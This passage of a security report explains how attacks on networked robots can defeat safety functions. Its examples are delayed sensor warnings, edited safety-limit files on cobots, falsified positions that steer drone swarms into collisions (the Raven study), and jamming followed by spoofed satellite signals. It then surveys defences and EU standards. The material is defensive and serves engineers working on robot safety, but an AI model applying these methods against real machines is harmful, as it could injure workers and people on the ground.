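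An attacker can make the calculated safe distance too short without changing the arm's speed. If the sensor's warning travels over a network and arrives 0.3 seconds late, the person and the slow arm move 0.63 metres closer during the delay, so the safe distance grows to about 1.4 metres. If the arm is instead carrying a part heavy enough to halve its braking, the safe distance grows to 1.32 metres. To detect late warnings, the receiver should require a fresh signal at short, fixed intervals and stop the arm when one is missing.

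Real calculations also add distance for errors in the sensor and the arm's position, and for how far someone can reach into the area before the sensor detects them. Installers sometimes don't have enough floor space for the longer distance and have to run the arm more slowly instead.

### A safety controller that does not take orders

The main controller has to accept orders to do its job, but a separate safety controller can be much more restrictive. It measures the arm's speed with its own sensors or its own readings of the joint sensors, and cuts the motor power if the speed exceeds a stored limit. If an attacker orders a speed of 1.5 metres a second, the main controller may start to carry out the order, but the safety controller stops the arm soon after it passes 0.5 metres a second. The 0.77-metre distance then remains nearly right, and the designer can add a small margin for the delay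 before the power goes off.

This protection works only if the main controller cannot overrule it. The safety controller must be able to cut the power without the main controller's help, because an attacker who has taken over the main controller can withhold that help. The two controllers also must not rely on a single speed reading that an attacker can falsify, or both will act on the wrong speed. The ABB arm's panel board, with its relays and fixed circuits, largely met these conditions.

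Modern safety controllers are usually programmable, since a cobot may weld one month and pack boxes the next. In a 2017 attack on a simulator, IOActive changed the file that stores a cobot's safety limits. If an attacker triples the speed limit, the safety controller will enforce the new limit and let the arm move three times as fast. The production server may show nothing unusual, and the worker has no reason to stand further away.

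Owners can make such changes harder by requiring someone to turn a physical key at the cabinet. They can also compare the settings with a signed copy stored elsewhere at every startup. A simple checksum isn't enough, because IOActive's false file matched it. Periodically measuring the arm's actual stopping distance is slower but catches mistakes as well as attacks.

Security measures can also interfere with safety. Gleirscher and colleagues warn of "deadly conflicts", in which access rules keep a safety function from data it needs. For instance, if a separation monitor has to log in to read a scanner, an expired password could leave it without readings. The arm should then stop, but a stop for an administrative reason may tempt the owner to remove the login.

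### False positions in collision avoidance

Most drones have no equivalent of the scanner around a cobot. They keep apart with collision-avoidance software, which in many designs relies on positions and speeds that the drones broadcast. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Yeke, Pant and colleagues tested how much damage a few false positions could do.

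The researchers attacked two methods for avoiding collisions, ORCA and GLAS. In ORCA, each robot calculates which combinations of speed and direction would cause a collision, then picks the safe combination closest to its preferred one. GLAS uses a neural network trained on examples from a planner that has the whole map. Both methods run on the robots themselves, without a central computer.

In each test, the attacker falsified one robot's reported position to send another off course. Suppose drones 1 and 4 are flying side by side past a block of houses. If drone 1's false position is directly in front of drone 4, drone 4 swerves and may pass the houses on the wrong side. The false position could come from a captured drone, a forged broadcast or false satellite signals.

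Yeke and colleagues built a tool called Raven to search for such positions. They gave it five goals: making a robot hit another robot, making it hit an obstacle, steering it into a chosen area ("herding"), stopping it from making progress ("deadlock") and at least doubling its travel time. Raven translates each goal into a score. For a collision with an obstacle, the score is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, minus their radii, so it reaches zero when they touch. Raven picks a time and a false position, simulates the flight, then adjusts the time and position to lower the score.

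The false positions also had to look plausible, so a robot could not appear to jump further than it could fly in one time step, and the error had to resemble ordinary satellite noise. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded with five false messages, and the fewest false messages needed to succeed.

| Goal | ORCA | Fewest messages | GLAS | Fewest messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a robot | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
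| Collision with an obstacle | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Herding | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 |
| Deadlock | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Delay | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |

None of these failures occurred in ten runs without an attack. Random false positions at random times were far less effective. They caused collisions in 10 per cent of runs with five messages and 20 per cent with ten, and never achieved the other goals. Raven usually needed a few seconds to find an attack on ORCA but several minutes to find one on GLAS.

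Yeke and colleagues measured these success rates for a very well-informed attacker, who knew the collision-avoidance method and every robot's start and destination. They also tested timing by shifting a deadlock attack, planned for six seconds into the flight, by up to two seconds either way. It succeeded in three of five trials but failed when it came one or two seconds late, because the robots had already passed the obstacle. When other robots flew between the falsified drone and the victim, the attacker needed about ten messages instead of five.

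The researchers ran the attacks in two simulators, one of which used the PX4 flight software. They also flew three small Crazyflie drones in a room 6 metres square, where the attack forced one drone to take a longer route around an obstacle. The collisions happened only in simulation.

Yeke and colleagues attribute the failures to several weaknesses. ORCA can change course abruptly after a single message. GLAS reacts more smoothly, which may explain why attacks on it often needed more messages. Both methods plan only a short way ahead and treat the positions they receive as accurate. GLAS also performed poorly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers increased the robots' radius from 0.15 to 0.5, its robots crashed into one another without any attack.

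When every available speed and direction could lead to a collision, ORCA picks the least dangerous one, which may still end in a crash. A false robot can create this situation by appearing to block the only gap. Stopping does not always help, because several robots may then wait for one another indefinitely.

To defend against these attacks, Yeke and colleagues propose authenticating messages, planning further ahead, smoothing sudden changes in reported positions and giving some robots priority when no safe choice remains. Authentication would not stop a captured drone, and smoothing delays the response to real changes of course. If two drones are approaching each other at 10 metres a second and the software waits half a second before accepting a change of course, they are 5 metres closer when it reacts.

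Detecting the false readings is also difficult. At normal settings, neither of two standard statistical detectors raised an alarm. At a more sensitive setting, the better one caught 89 per cent of the false readings, but only 39 per cent of its alarms were correct. It also flagged 19 per cent of normal readings. For a receiver that takes five readings a second, that is about one false alarm a second, too many for a drone to stop at every alarm and still complete a search.

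Yeke and colleagues also examined 32,190 public PX4 flight logs and found that only 0.8 per cent of the drones used cameras or laser scanners, which could show whether a neighbouring drone is really there. This supports their decision to test drones without these sensors, although people who upload flight logs may not be typical drone owners.

### Choosing what to do after a failed check

A robot that detects a bad message must then choose a response, and Gleirscher and colleagues warn that the response must not cause a worse problem than the attack. The table compares five options. The comparison is based on how robot arms and drones work, not on a trial of the options.

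| Response | Arm near people | Drone in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually the safest choice, but may hold a trapped hand and halts production | Stopping the motors makes it fall |
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance while work continues | Leaves more time to avoid others; an aircraft with fixed wings needs a minimum speed |
| Hold position | The arm stands still under monitoring | Hovering drains the battery, and the drone drifts if its position is false |
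| Return | Moving to the home position may hit someone | The drone may follow false satellite signals, or meet others on the way back |
| Continue alone | Possible if the safety functions work without the network | Needs its own sensors and a route that others will not cross |

Stopping an arm protects the people beside it but gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the factory. If workers need five minutes to inspect and restart a welding cell, one bad message every five minutes keeps it idle all day. If this goes on for a week, someone may switch off the check that triggers the stops.

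The response can depend on what failed. If a job order has an invalid signature, the station computer can discard it and finish the current job, because the arm's safety doesn't depend on that order. If a signal from the scanner fails its check, the arm has to stop, because the system can no longer reliably detect whether anyone is close. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, describes the same principle for safety data, under which a machine must go into a safe state once it detects an irregularity in the integrity of its safety control system.

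Cutting the motors is seldom a safe state for a drone 30 metres up. Ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground after about 2.5 seconds at 24 metres a second, possibly where the rescuers are standing. Hovering is better for a short time, but all twelve drones may have to come down within minutes of one another as their batteries run out.

The swarm's owner could prepare for this before take-off by giving each drone its own emergency height. Twelve drones, for example, could have heights from 40 to 95 metres, 5 metres apart. A drone that no longer trusts its neighbours moves to its own height using its pressure sensor, then returns along a stored route. This prevents most collisions without any messages, though drones could still collide while changing height or landing. If the satellite signals are false too, the drone needs another way to navigate or a safe place to land nearby.

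An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. Gleirscher and colleagues note that a degraded system can have weaknesses that a fully working one lacks. Once the drones ignore one another's messages, for example, they can no longer compare their satellite positions with distances to their neighbours. An attacker could therefore jam the radio and then send false satellite signals.

The EU's Machinery Regulation limits what a remote supervisor can order a mobile machine to do when it works autonomously, as warehouse robots do. The supervisor may only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state (Council of the EU, 2023). The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives it an order. An attacker who steals the supervisor's login could therefore halt the robots but should not be able to send one into a worker.

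Under the same text, the machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If a manufacturer treats a lost radio link as inactive, someone with a jammer can stop every robot in the warehouse. It is reasonable to accept such stoppages to protect people on the ground, but the rule would be dangerous if a designer copied it for drones.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. In the welding cell, the arm resumes after the worker has left and, in the more dangerous situations, has also acknowledged a notice. If an attacker can forge that acknowledgement over the network, the arm may restart while the worker is still inside. The cell should therefore use its own sensors to confirm that the worker has left, even when it receives an acknowledgement.

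### Accidents, demonstrations and estimates

Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite US government data from 2014 that link industrial robots to at least 33 workplace deaths and injuries over 30 years. They also cite a 2013 work that put industrial robot accidents in Germany at more than 100 a year. In 2016, a robot in an Alabama car-parts factory crushed Regina Elsea, aged 20. Investigators reported 23 safety violations, and the company had to pay a $2.5 million fine.

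Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues attribute none of these accidents to an attack. They were arguing that hacked robots could hurt people, so they had good reason to include any such case they knew of. But their list ends in 2018 and covers only accidents that became public.

Some attacks could also be mistaken for accidents. The same paper cites a study that linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries between 2000 and 2013. The causes included uncontrolled movements and machines that switched themselves on or off. These were probably faults, but an attack could produce the same behaviour. Gleirscher and colleagues knew of no published work on how to investigate a cobot after a suspected attack.

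Demonstrations provide stronger evidence for the early steps in the chain. Researchers have rotated a real cobot's joint against its operator's commands, driven small wheeled robots into walls and diverted a real drone. They worked under controlled conditions and often started with access that an attacker would first have to gain. None of these experiments measured how often a safety function would then fail or a person would be in the way.

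Estimates of injuries are even weaker. Nobody can work out how many injuries the database group's 81 potentially dangerous robot flaws could cause without knowing how many robots have them, who can reach those robots and which safety functions the robots have.

### What standards and law require

By December 2026, several standards and EU laws linked robot safety to security, but most of the legal duties had not yet taken effect.

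| Rule | Main point for robot teams | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety of industrial robots, including security where it affects safety | Published in 2025 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | In use |
| EN 50742 | Protection of machine safety against tampering | In its final vote in October 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of new machines, including their connections and software | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
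| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, has a new edition dated 5 February 2025, according to BSI's *Robotics. Safety requirements* (2025). The American standards institute ANSI says the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements to the extent that they apply to robot safety. These requirements would cover protection for the speed setting in the distance example, but not a password on a production report.

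The new edition also includes rules for collaborative robots that were previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. It sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, and the safety equipment maker IDEC explains that each class has a level of protection that matches its risk. An attacker who could raise a robot's maximum force or speed might therefore undermine the basis for its classification.

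IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial systems in general. IBF Solutions lists three parts that matter to machine builders: Part 4-1 on product development, Part 3-3 on whole systems and Part 4-2 on components. Part 3-3 requires that a system be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The designer chooses the safe response, such as stopping an arm or keeping a fan running.

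The Machinery Regulation makes some of this law. According to IBF Solutions, section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III says that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a dangerous situation. Section 1.2.1 covers the safety and reliability of control systems. The regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of lawful and unlawful changes to their software or settings. After an accident with job B, this evidence could show whether someone had altered the safety limits, though not necessarily who had changed the order's priority.

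Under the Council of the EU text, remote-controlled machines must also respond only to signals from the intended control units, which comes close to requiring authentication.

The regulation's exclusions include means of transport by air, machines built for military or police purposes, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories (Certifico, *Regulation on machinery*, 2026). It will therefore apply to cobots and warehouse robots but probably not to many flying drones.

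EN 50742 is meant to give manufacturers a practical way to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, says the standard covers accidental and intentional corruption that could make a machine dangerous. Under one approach, the manufacturer gives each safety function a security level from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, for a highly probable attack. Manufacturers that already follow IEC 62443 can use its relevant parts instead.

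Worried by the delay in finishing this standard, machine builders asked the European Commission in January 2026 to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that companies would otherwise have too little time and might have to prove compliance twice. Certifico's August 2026 edition, which includes amendments up to July, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

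One of those amendments concerns AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people near a robot arm. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical rules for such systems will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply.

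The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. It can apply to drones that the Machinery Regulation excludes, but it exempts products certified under EU aviation law. Its reporting duties have already begun. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a flaw, and within a month for an incident.

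If attackers began exploiting the PolyScope 5 flaw tomorrow, Universal Robots would have to report it on this timetable once it learned of the attacks. The flaw's discovery in May would not have triggered the duty even if the rules had applied then, because CISA had no reports of exploitation. The new reports should gradually improve the evidence on real attacks, but they cover product security, and injuries may be reported to a different authority.

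The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act include building products securely and fixing their flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives 11 December 2027 as the date for these duties. The Machinery Regulation likewise concerns new machines, and EN 50742 will not apply to those installed before its publication. A cobot that a factory installed in 2020 can keep running under the older rules, so its owner must decide whether to check who can change its speed limit.
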